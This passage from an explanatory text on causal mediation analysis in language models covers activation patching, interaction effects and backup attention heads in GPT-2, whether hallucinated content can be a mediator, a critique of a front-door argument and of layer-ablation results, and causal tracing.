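An effect is identifiable if the data a study can collect would determine its value. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* lists the assumptions medical researchers need to identify each part of the decomposition. The controlled direct effect requires that no unmeasured variable causes both the treatment and the outcome, or both the mediator and the outcome. The other three parts also require that no unmeasured variable causes both the treatment and the mediator, and that the treatment doesn't affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

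Randomising the drug makes it independent of the patient's prior health, but patients still decide how much aspirin to take. Those with more severe disease may take more and also recover less often. The last assumption can fail even when researchers measure severity perfectly. For example, the drug may disturb sleep, and poor sleep may lead patients to take more aspirin and recover more slowly. Sleep is then a common cause of aspirin use and recovery that the drug affects.

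Researchers could randomise the aspirin as well, but Pearl shows that this still isn't enough for the pure effects. For the pure indirect effect, the standard condition is that

$$Y(a', m) \perp M(a) \mid W \quad \text{for every value } m,$$

where $W$ is a set of measured characteristics that neither the drug nor the aspirin affects. Among patients with the same characteristics, how well someone would recover without the drug on a fixed dose of aspirin must be independent of the dose they would choose on the drug. No trial can check this, because no patient is both on and off the drug at the same time.

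When the condition holds without any $W$ and there are no hidden common causes, the pure indirect effect follows from ordinary frequencies:

$$\text{pure indirect effect} = \sum_m E(Y \mid a', m)\,\bigl[P(m \mid a) - P(m \mid a')\bigr].$$

Suppose 30 percent of untreated patients and 70 percent of treated patients take aspirin. Among untreated patients, 50 percent recover with aspirin and 40 percent without it. The pure indirect effect is (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.04, or four percentage points. But if the treatment makes some patients start taking aspirin and an equal number stop, aspirin use is equally common in both groups and the formula gives zero. The true effect could still be large if aspirin helps the patients who start and harms the ones who stop.

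Researchers cannot observe one patient under both treatments, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. They can rerun a network, however, so they can compute $Y(a', M(a))$ for each pair of prompts without relying on averages. They also set the mediator directly, so no common cause can influence it.

A transformer violates the last assumption on the medical list. The prompt affects the activations of earlier layers, which in turn influence both the mediator and the outcome. Such common causes would make the effect unidentifiable in a clinic, but they are not a problem in a network, because the researcher knows their values in both runs and can hold them at either value.

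Rerunning the model doesn't show whether an effect will hold for other prompts. Random sampling also brings back some uncertainty if the outcome is a label on the written answer rather than the log-odds. If a researcher only observes the mediator, such as a property of text the model has already written, hidden common causes are a problem again and methods such as the front-door criterion become relevant.

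### Scale and boundaries in the first study of a language model

Vig and colleagues measured effects as proportional changes in a ratio of probabilities, that of "he" to "she" in their example with the nurse. If $y$ is this ratio, their indirect effect is

$$\frac{y(a', M(a))}{y(a')} - 1.$$

Changing "nurse" to "man" had a total effect of about 93 on this scale. The full set had 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In the small version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues patched each neuron at the profession word separately, and the indirect effects added up to 4.0. When they patched all the neurons at once, the effect was 112.3. For the largest version, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. They concluded that neurons combine "synergistically".

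Much of this gap may come from measuring effects as proportional changes. A proportional effect of 112.3 multiplies the ratio by 113.3, or adds about 4.7 to the log-odds. Very small proportional effects nearly equal the corresponding changes in log-odds, so if most neurons had small effects, their sum would be close to 4 in log-odds too. This conversion is rough, because the published figures are averages over prompts and because neurons in successive layers pass on some of the same change. But a difference between 4 and 4.7 would be far weaker evidence of synergy than one between 4 and 112.

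The same thing happens in the worked example. The table shows the example's four outcomes converted to the proportional scale and to the probability of Yangon when only the two cities are counted.

| Scale | Total | Pure indirect | Pure direct | Interaction | Total indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Proportional change in the ratio | 53.6 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 43.7 | 47.2 |
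| Probability | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −0.13 | 0.22 |

Interaction makes up an eighth of the total effect in log-odds and about four fifths of it on the proportional scale. In probabilities it is negative, which would suggest redundancy. These differences come from the choice of scale, not from any change in the model. One advantage of log-odds for questions about mechanism is that they are the difference between two of the model's final scores, so converting scores into probabilities can't create an interaction. Probabilities may be more relevant to someone who wants to know how often users will see the false answer. Vig and colleagues repeated their main analyses with three other metrics and found that the broad patterns held, but the ranking of components can stay the same while the size of the interaction varies.

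Which components the mediator includes matters as much as the scale. When Vig and colleagues patched all neurons at the profession word, the indirect effect equalled the total effect by definition, because the prompts differed nowhere else. Extending the mediator in the Myanmar example to every position after layer 15 would also make the two effects equal, without showing which positions matter. A single neuron, however, may have an effect too small to measure. Groups of neurons lie between these extremes, but a layer with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible groups, as Mueller and colleagues note, not counting directions that mix neurons.

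To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" in sentences where the pronoun could refer to either of two people. Their mediator was the head's attention weights, which leaves out the values that the head copies. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them. The heads seemed to work almost independently, since the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7 to 11.3 percent across model sizes.

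Vig and colleagues then tested for interaction by plotting each head's total indirect effect on each sentence against its pure indirect effect. Without interaction, every point would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, with an $R^2$ of 0.78, so the two effects agreed on average but not for every head and sentence.

### Every component has a bypass

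Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that interaction follows from the transformer's architecture. A head or MLP adds its output to the residual stream, and everything already in the stream continues past it. They call this route around the component the bypass. An attention head's bypass consists of the incoming stream and the other heads in the same layer, while an MLP's bypass is the stream it reads. No single head or MLP is a bottleneck, so a researcher can't avoid interaction by choosing a different one.

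Let $h$ be the output of the component under $a$ and $r$ the bypass, with $h'$ and $r'$ for their values under $a'$. Later layers receive only the sum. If $\Psi$ is the function that turns this sum into the outcome, the four outcomes are

$$Y(a) = \Psi(r+h), \quad Y(a', M(a)) = \Psi(r'+h), \quad Y(a, M(a')) = \Psi(r+h'), \quad Y(a') = \Psi(r'+h').$$

Putting $h$ into the run on $a'$ measures the component's effect with the bypass at baseline. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this is a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense: the effect along chosen arrows of the causal graph while all other arrows carry baseline values. Putting $h'$ into the run on $a$ measures the component's effect with the bypass also changed, so it includes the interaction.

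Researchers call these two operations denoising and noising. In the experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, $a$ is a clean prompt that the model completes correctly and $a'$ is a corrupted version. Restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run therefore estimates the pure indirect effect, while corrupting an activation in the clean run estimates the total indirect effect. In a study of hallucination the two effects swap, because $a$ is the prompt that leads to the error. Restoring a truthful activation in the hallucinating run gives the total indirect effect, and inserting an activation from the hallucinating run into the truthful run gives the pure indirect effect.

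The size of the interaction has a bound. Write $\delta_M = h - h'$ for the change in the component's output and $\delta_B = r - r'$ for the change in the bypass. Then

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|,$$

where $P$ is the parallelogram whose corners are the four sums above and $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the outcome curves. If $\Psi$ is close to a straight-line function between the corners, the interaction is negligible. It is exactly zero if the two prompts produce the same component output or the same bypass. Halving both changes while keeping the baseline fixed reduces the bound to a quarter or less. But it is only an upper bound, and two very different prompts can still have a small interaction if the changes happen not to affect each other.

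### Backup heads and conflicting rankings

To find out how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues returned to a well-studied task in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had described 26 attention heads involved in this task. Some detect that a name occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end. Wang and colleagues had ablated heads both singly and in groups, which revealed backup heads that became important only after the name movers were ablated.

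Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both indirect effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts contained three names, none repeated. The outcome was the difference between the two names' scores, which equals their log-odds. The heads below are identified by layer and number.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
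| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20) |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| 3.0 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 | 0.54 (5) |

Head 9.6 has the second-largest pure indirect effect, yet corrupting it in the clean run slightly improves the answer. Head 5.5 shows the reverse pattern because its output is useful only if later heads can act on a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt doesn't have one. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by the pure measure, but between 15th and 128th by the total measure. The pure indirect effect also varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its mean for 22 of the 26 heads.

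The group ablations don't support reading every negative interaction as a sign of backup. Three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers have clearly negative interactions, yet their effects are about the same whether the name movers are intact or ablated. Head 10.2 has a much weaker interaction of −0.07, but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when all three name movers are ablated. A head's interaction score measures its relation to the rest of the model as a whole, so it can't be used to identify which component would take over.

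The interaction between two particular components needs a separate measure. If a researcher corrupts $M_1$ and $M_2$ together in the run on $a$,

$$Y(a) - Y(a, M_1(a'), M_2(a')) = \text{TIE}_1 + \text{TIE}_2 + \text{xINT}_{12},$$

where TIE is the total indirect effect of each component alone and xINT is their cross-interaction. A positive value means that each matters more once the other is gone, as with backups. For example, on a task in which GPT-2 must complete a year so that an event ends after it began, ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which leaves a cross-interaction of 0.216.

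Larger groups have more interaction terms, one for each subset of two or more components. The 26 heads alone have more than 67 million such subsets. Medical statisticians face a similar problem, usually with far fewer mediators. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* notes that the effects of individual paths don't generally add up to the total effect if each path is measured with all the others at baseline.

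Some effects reverse when other heads are ablated. Ablating all the heads outside the 26 lowered the score for the correct name by 1.44 when the 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 were already ablated. Two "negative name movers" within the 26 push towards the wrong name, but ablating head 8.6, which belongs to the group that steers attention, roughly halves their harm. A component that promotes a false answer might likewise depend on one that is useful in other contexts, and ablating the first could have a different effect once another intervention is in place.

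### The choice of prompts

These results depend heavily on the choice of corrupted prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a symmetric replacement of names, which leaves the repetition in place, the interactions largely disappeared and the two rankings nearly matched. Vig and colleagues also replaced a word with a similar one when they swapped "she" for "he" in the experiment with attention heads, which may be why they found so little interaction.

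However, similar prompts can hide components that matter. With the symmetric replacement, head 5.5 and the other three heads of its type would have dropped out of the top 26. Both runs contain a repeated name, so patching can't show that detecting the repetition matters. For a false answer, the closest contrast might be the same question about two countries. This would help locate where the model stores each capital, but it could miss a component that responds to whether the model has any information about the country. Comparing a real country with an invented one would include that component's effect, but it would also change much more of the network and so allow a larger interaction.

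Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not study any task that involves hallucination, so we can't infer from their results how large the interaction is when a model states something false. A researcher can measure it with one extra patched run per mediator and prompt pair. For every head in GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompt pairs, patching in both directions takes 288,000 runs instead of 144,000. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads for cross-interaction would take another 10.3 million runs.

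## Whether hallucinated content can be a mediator

The mediators described so far are parts of the network, such as the output of an attention head or the residual stream at one word. *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes "hallucinated contents" as a mediator. In its causal graph, these form inside the model alongside truthful contents, and both then pass into the text. If such a variable exists, removing it would remove the false statements without affecting the true ones.

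"Hallucinated content" could refer to a claim's falsity, the claim itself, or the model's poor grounds for making it, and only some of these can be mediators.

### Four conditions on a mediator

Researchers can describe one system with many sets of variables. Woodward (2015) observes in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that this choice affects which causal relationships they find, and he defends several criteria for choosing well.

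A gas grill, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), illustrates the conditions a mediator must meet. The knob controls the gas, the gas feeds the flame once someone presses the igniter, and the flame cooks the meat, so the flame lies on the path from the knob to the meat. The flame can vary from off to high. Someone can set it without touching the knob, such as by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. A cook can also see how high the flame is without looking at the meat, so the flame is defined separately from the outcome.

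Violating the last condition can produce correlation without causation. In the encyclopedia's example, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are unrelated variables, $U = X + Y$ and $W = Y + Z$. $U$ and $W$ are correlated because they share $Y$, but neither causes the other. Defining the mediator of hallucination as "whatever state leads to a false answer" would be a similar mistake, because that variable would predict false answers perfectly in any model.

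Being settable is also a stricter condition than it looks, because an instruction to change a variable can be ambiguous. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL, two types with opposite relations to heart disease. The effect of raising total cholesterol by 20 points depends on which type goes up, and this ambiguity would remain even in a study with no confounding or random error.

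### Falsity

Suppose a model had been trained only on texts from before Myanmar's government moved to Naypyidaw in November 2005, and someone ran it on "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" in October 2005 and again in December. With the same weights, every activation would be the same in both runs. The model would answer "Yangon" both times, although that answer would be true in October and false in December.

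The argument that falsity is not an internal property can be set out in five steps:

1. The prompt, the weights and any random draws together fix every activation in a run.
2. Two runs can agree in all of these and still differ in whether the answer is false.
3. So no activation, and no combination of activations, is the same thing as falsity.
4. Each layer computes its output only from activations and weights.
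5. So falsity makes no difference to later layers or to the text beyond the difference the activations already make.

If this is right, nobody can set falsity in the way that a mediator requires. A researcher could make the model claim something else, but that is an intervention on the claim. Moving the capital would change whether the claim is false without changing anything in the network. Similarly, if the grill is too hot for what the guest ordered, the guest can change that by ordering the meat well done, but the meat will cook exactly as before.

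Steps 1 and 4 describe how the software works. Rounding can differ slightly between runs on parallel hardware, but we can count that among the random draws. Step 2 is easier to dispute, because one could object that "the capital is Yangon" makes a claim about October when the model writes it in October and a different claim when it writes it in December. The example can avoid this by comparing the real December 2005 with an imagined one in which the government postponed the move, so that the date and the claim are the same and only the facts differ.

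Arithmetic is a more serious exception. "7 × 8 = 54" is necessarily false, so two identical runs can't differ in whether it is true. Steps 2 and 3 fail here because a state that represents this equation always represents a falsehood. Step 4 still holds because later layers compute from the representation of 54, and nobody can change whether the equation is false without changing the equation itself. Falsity in arithmetic is therefore not a separate mediator either, although for a different reason.

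The argument also doesn't cover hallucination in summaries, where the output is judged against a source document. The document is part of the model's input, so a network could in principle compute whether its draft answer conflicts with the document. Whether any model does this is an empirical question.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general version of the argument in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980). He argued that computational processes have access only to the formal properties of representations, roughly their shapes, and not to whether the representations are true. One of his examples is a program by Terry Winograd that appears to move toy blocks and answer questions about them. The blocks don't exist, but the programmer has filled the program's memory with the data it would contain if they did. All the program's beliefs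 about its surroundings are therefore false, and this makes no difference to how it runs.

Fodor concludes that a psychology of this kind could study belief but not knowledge, since nobody can know what isn't so. "Hallucination" is like "knowledge" because both words describe a state partly by how it relates to the world. Fodor acknowledges an opposing tradition that classifies mental states by their causes in the environment. On that view, Macbeth would have been in a different state if the dagger had been real. Researchers can classify states that way, but doing so won't help them predict the next layer's output. Fodor also admits that his notion of "formal" remains intuitive, but the argument about transformers doesn't depend on that notion, because anyone can inspect the operations a layer performs.

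Falsity can still have effects in a larger causal graph. If a user who knows the right answer replies "No, it's Naypyidaw", the error influences the model's next answer through the user. It can also do so through a search tool that returns a page contradicting the model, and when developers penalise false answers in training, falsity influences the weights. The argument excludes falsity as a mediator only between a prompt and its answer in a single run with no outside feedback.

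### The represented claim

Before the model writes "Yangon", some of its activations already favour Yangon over other cities. We can call the answer they favour the "represented claim". This variable can take other values, such as Naypyidaw or Mandalay, and patching can set it, as in Lincroft and colleagues' experiment that changed Rome to Paris. The represented claim is on the causal path to the model's answer if setting it changes that answer.

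Defining the mediator separately from the outcome takes more care. After the final layer, "the state favours Yangon" means nearly the same as "Yangon gets the highest score", which is the outcome itself. Researchers learn more from a representation in the middle layers, provided they identify it using other prompts rather than the answer they want to explain.

The cholesterol problem also applies here. A researcher could make the network "represent Naypyidaw" at the word "Myanmar" in layer 15, at the last word in layer 25, or in both places, and might get three different results. The patched vector will usually carry other information too. Mueller and colleagues describe a similar problem with refusals: a model might decline a request because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a demographic group. A patch that changed both representations couldn't show which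 one mattered. A claim of mediation therefore has to specify the layer, the position and, if possible, the direction in activation space.

With those details supplied, the represented claim meets all four conditions. "Hallucinated content" can therefore be a mediator if the phrase means content that happens to be false. But in October 2005, the same content in the same activations would have mediated the prompt's effect on a true answer, so there is no reason to expect one patch to remove false claims in general unless they share some internal property besides being false.

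### The model's estimate of its own support

Lack of support in the training data might be such a property. A model that has learned where someone was born is presumably in a different state when it reads their name than a model that has learned nothing about them. For researchers who define a hallucination as a statement without such support, this difference is close to being the hallucination itself. They could accept the argument about falsity but reply that it uses the wrong definition of hallucination.

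Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, provide some evidence for this reply. They gave two open models 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted. They called the error an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

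Existing detectors distinguished LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations from correct answers quite well, with AUROCs between about 0.86 and 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. For associated hallucinations, it was between 0.48 and 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether its answer is true.

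One of their examples unintentionally illustrates the difference. They describe "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" as a false answer that uses the same association as the correct "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago". But Obama attended universities in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago, so the second answer is also false. Correcting its label doesn't change anything in the network.

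The division is less sharp than the names suggest. The cut-off is the average shift for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, perhaps about half. These answers would count as unassociated under the same test, so a small shift isn't by itself a sign of error.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also finds that internal signals of truthfulness depend mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and mostly on the generated answer itself when it doesn't. The paper reports that probes can predict which case applies from the model's internal representations, and suggests that models have some awareness of the distinction. However, a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it detects.

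Strictly speaking, support in the training data is also external to the run, since two different datasets could in principle lead to the same weights. A network can have an estimate of how well the training data support its answer, but that estimate may be wrong. Support also differs from truth, since the Chicago answers are false despite the strong associations behind them, and a lucky guess at a birthday is true without any. Researchers who replace falsity with estimated support therefore get an internal variable, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is false.

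The estimate meets most of the conditions for a mediator. It could be high or low, and researchers can try to measure it at the name, before the model has produced an answer. They could also set it if they found a direction that encodes it. It is harder to show that the estimate is on the causal path. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse, it learned to refuse 82 percent of the questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 33 percent of those that had led to associated ones. Training can evidently connect refusal to this difference between internal states. To find out whether the model already uses the difference without such training, researchers would have to change the estimate in the original model without changing its stored facts.

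Even then, the estimate would probably explain only part of a hallucination. A low value might determine whether the model answers or declines, but it wouldn't explain why the model said Brenda Johnston was born in Portland rather than Denver.

### The front-door criterion

Li and colleagues justify their mediator using the front-door criterion, which Pearl (1995) introduced in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* for studies in which the treatment and the outcome share an unmeasured cause. His example is smoking and lung cancer, with tar deposits in the lungs as the mediator. A hidden gene might both cause cancer and make people crave nicotine, so comparing smokers with non-smokers could exaggerate the harm of smoking.

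A back-door path from a variable is one that starts with an arrow pointing into it. The criterion has three conditions:

- The mediator intercepts every directed path from the treatment to the outcome.
- There is no back-door path between the treatment and the mediator.
- The treatment blocks every back-door path between the mediator and the outcome.

Under these conditions the effect of setting the treatment to $x$, written $do(x)$, follows from observed frequencies alone:

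$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', m)\,P(x').$$

Suppose that half of a population smokes, and that 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers have tar deposits. The invented cancer rates are:

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 31% | 21% |
| Non-smokers | 19% | 9% |

Overall, 30 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers get cancer, a difference of 20 points. The inner sum of the formula isolates the effect of tar by averaging the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers, weighted by their population shares. The average rate is 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.25 with tar and 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.15 without it. The outer sum weights these two rates by how common tar would be. If everyone smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.24, and if nobody did, it would be 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.16. Smoking therefore causes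 8 of the 20 points, and the gene accounts for the other 12.

The result depends on smoking causing cancer only through tar. Suppose smoking also added 5 points to the risk by some means other than tar, so that the rates for smokers were 36 and 26 percent. The formula would still give 8 points, but the true effect would be 13.

In their version of the criterion, Li and colleagues correctly require that $X$ affect $Y$ only through the mediator $M$, but they also require that $X$ and $Y$ be independent given $M$. In the table they are not, since among people with tar, 31 percent of smokers get cancer and only 19 percent of non-smokers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in a graph with the same structure, the hidden common cause keeps the treatment and the outcome correlated even after we condition on the mediator.

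If the added requirement did hold, $P(y \mid x', m)$ would equal $P(y \mid m)$, and the formula would reduce to the ordinary frequency $P(y \mid x)$, with nothing to adjust for. Li and colleagues suppose, as an example, that coffee affects heart disease only through caffeine, and say that coffee is unrelated to heart disease once we know a person's caffeine intake. But if stress led people both to drink coffee and to develop heart disease, the two would still be related among people with the same caffeine intake. Researchers need the criterion for exactly this situation.

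### Truthful and hallucinated content as separate paths

In the graph of Li and colleagues, a prompt $X$ produces latent factors $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ inside the model, which produce truthful content $T$ and hallucinated content $H$. Together, $T$ and $H$ produce the text $Y$. The latent factors are the treatment and $H$ is the mediator. The table shows whether Pearl's conditions hold for this graph and for a real transformer in which the treatment is the prompt and the mediator is the output of one attention layer.

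| Condition | Graph with $T$ and $H$ | Transformer with one attention layer as mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator intercepts every directed path | Fails, because $Z$ also reaches $Y$ through $T$ | Fails, because the residual stream bypasses the layer |
| No back-door path between treatment and mediator | Holds | Holds if the researcher chooses the prompt |
| Treatment blocks back-door paths between mediator and outcome | Holds, since the only such path is $H \leftarrow Z \rightarrow T \rightarrow Y$ | Holds only because the prompt fixes every earlier state |

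Li and colleagues might answer that they care only about the hallucinated contents of the text, which they say the latent factors can affect only through $H$. This is true by definition if $H$ simply means whatever produces false text, but then $H$ is not defined independently of the outcome. If $H$ has an independent definition, the claim may be wrong. For example, a model might correctly represent Yangon as Myanmar's largest city and then name it as the capital because a country's largest city is usually its capital, in which case the false answer would come from truthful content.

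The graph also contains no hidden common cause, which makes the criterion unnecessary. Li and colleagues mention biased training data as the origin of hallucinated content, but the training data are the same for every run of a given model, so they can't explain why two prompts lead to different answers. Within a run, a researcher can read and set every activation.

The formula also can't be computed from ordinary runs. The term $P(y \mid x', m)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ when the prompt is $x'$ and the mediator has a value $m$ that may come from a different prompt. Since a prompt fixes its own activations, this combination never occurs unless the two prompts happen to produce the same value. Pearl's definition of identifiability assumes that every combination has positive probability. Patching creates the missing combinations, but a researcher who can patch can measure the effect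 directly and doesn't need the formula.

*Causal Prompting* (2024) applies the criterion with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, as the mediator between the prompt and the answer. It estimates how likely each chain is given the prompt, and then how each chain affects the answer, averaged over prompts. This is front-door adjustment with both sums of the formula, but the first condition is still doubtful because the prompt usually remains in the model's input and can influence the answer directly. The paper observes that models often reason correctly at first and are then misled by bias in the last step.

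*Causal Prompting* also says that it ignores possible common causes of the reasoning and other variables so that the graph fits the criterion. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to a related simplification, the assumption that no observed variables interact with the chain of thought, and proposes a conditional version of the adjustment that accounts for such variables.

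### Disabling one attention layer at a time

To test their proposal in real models, Li and colleagues defined $H$ as "the self-attention layers that contain hallucinated contents". They then disabled one attention layer at a time by setting the outputs of all its heads to zero, and measured the model's accuracy. They used no independent test of what a layer contains, so a layer counts as hallucinatory only if disabling it improves accuracy.

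Setting a layer to zero is an ablation, not front-door adjustment, because it uses no frequencies and neither of the formula's sums. It also removes everything the heads in that layer carry, including any truthful content they copy from earlier words. If $T$ and $H$ both pass through the layer, the experiment can't separate them. Yu and colleagues intervene more selectively by patching a state from a truthful run into a hallucinating one, so the component still supplies content.

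Li and colleagues tested four open models with two to seven billion parameters: LLaMA 2-7B-Chat, Gemma-2B-instruct, Gemma-7B-instruct and Mistral-7B-v0.1. In each model they disabled eight to ten of the 18 to 32 layers. They ran the TruthfulQA benchmark, whose 817 questions often invite a popular misconception, five times for each layer and averaged the results. They also ran a random sample of 500 questions from the HaluEval benchmark twice. GPT-3.5-turbo judged each answer true or false against lists of correct and incorrect answers.

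Disabling layer 3 of LLaMA raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 2 points, and disabling layer 13 of the smaller Gemma model raised its accuracy on HaluEval by about 4 points. None of the layers tested in Mistral improved its accuracy on TruthfulQA when disabled. Disabling middle layers, such as layers 12 and 16 of LLaMA, often made accuracy much worse.

The improvements are small, given that each is the best result from eight or nine layers. Suppose that disabling a layer changes the verdict on a fifth of the 500 HaluEval questions. A gain of 4 points would then mean that 60 answers became correct and 40 became incorrect. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a single layer would gain that much less than 3 percent of the time, but the best of nine would do so about one time in five. On the same assumption, the best of eight layers would more likely than not gain 2 points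 on TruthfulQA. The real share of changed verdicts may differ, and averaging over repeated runs removes some of the noise, but neither gain is convincing without a test on new questions.

Disabling a layer could also raise a model's measured accuracy by making it more evasive, without the model getting any more facts right. The instructions to the judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, included a worked example about swallowing watermelon seeds that listed "I have no comments" among the correct answers. Li and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate.

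Two of the published examples show how difficult it is to label answers as true or false. When asked which US state produces the most peaches, LLaMA answered that the peach state is Georgia. This is true, since that is Georgia's nickname, but the judge marked it false because the right answer is California. With layer 8 disabled, the model answered California. In the other example, the smaller Gemma model answered that all roads lead to the same dead end, which counted as false. After the intervention, it answered that they lead to different destinations, which counted as true. Neither intervention shows that a layer contained a falsehood.

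Li and colleagues infer that layers near the start and end of a network tend to convey hallucinations and that middle layers may hold factual knowledge. A simpler explanation is that models depend less on some layers than on others. Disabling a dispensable layer would leave accuracy about the same, with small random gains and losses, while disabling an important one would damage many kinds of answers. The results for Mistral fit this explanation well. Disabling its first or last layers largely preserved its accuracy on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues count this as further evidence that such layers represent hallucinated content, but disabling layers that represent hallucinated content should improve accuracy.

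### What survives of the proposal

An attention layer's output is a legitimate mediator, and the ablations show that some layers matter much more than others for accuracy on these benchmarks. The losses from disabling middle layers are better evidence for this than the small gains. The results don't require a separate variable for hallucinated content, but researchers can still test whether false content passes through identifiable states if they define that content without reference to its truth.

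Countries that have moved their capitals would be useful test cases, because the same answer can be true in one prompt and false in another. Lagos was the capital of Nigeria until 1991, when Abuja replaced it. A researcher could collect one vector when the model correctly answers Lagos to a prompt about 1985, and another when it wrongly answers Lagos to a prompt about the present. The researcher could then patch each vector into a prompt that the model completes with Abuja, and measure how strongly it pushes the answer towards Lagos.

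If the effects were equal, the represented city would be enough to explain both answers. A consistent difference across many countries would suggest that something else accompanies the false answers, such as weaker support. The date in the prompt could also cause a difference, so the researcher would need control prompts that change only the date and have the same correct capital.

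## Interventions on activations and what each can show

To test whether a state carries false content, a researcher has to change the state and see what happens to the answer. Procedures differ in the value they substitute, and that value determines what a change in the answer means. The examples again use the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", with probabilities of 0.6 for Yangon and 0.2 for Naypyidaw. All results for this prompt are invented.

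### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the states that connect the subject of a sentence with the model's answer. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt and saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vector for "Myanmar" before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's initial token vectors.
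3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one state to its value from the clean run, such as the residual stream at "Myanmar" after layer 15. The later layers then compute from the restored state.

Suppose Yangon's probability in the three runs is 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35. The total effect of the noise is 0.55, and restoring the state recovers 0.30 of it, or 55 percent. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports recovery as a percentage of the total effect. The 0.30 is a pure indirect effect with the noised prompt as baseline. Restoring the state is therefore sufficient to bring back much of the answer's probability while the rest of the network still processes a corrupted name.

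Meng and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them almost directly.

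The evidence for MLPs comes from restoring several adjacent layers together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Restoring three, five and ten layers together produced peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peaks of the summed effects. Single layers showed only a weak peak, so the finding applies to a group of layers rather than any one layer.

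Meng and colleagues traced correct answers. Tracing the false answer "Yangon" will find states that connect Myanmar with Yangon, but it won't show why the model prefers Yangon to Naypyidaw, because the noise obscures the country, which the model needs to produce either city. Using probability as the outcome also hides components that oppose the false answer. If noise has already reduced Yangon's probability to 0.05, restoring such a component can't lower it by more than 0.05. In the task with Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda detected a head that reduces the model's preference for the right name when they measured log-odds, but missed it when they measured probability.

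### Patching between matched prompts

Researchers can also replace the noise with a second prompt, for example by comparing the undated Myanmar prompt with one that begins "Since 2006". The direction of the patch then determines whether they measure the pure or the total indirect effect.

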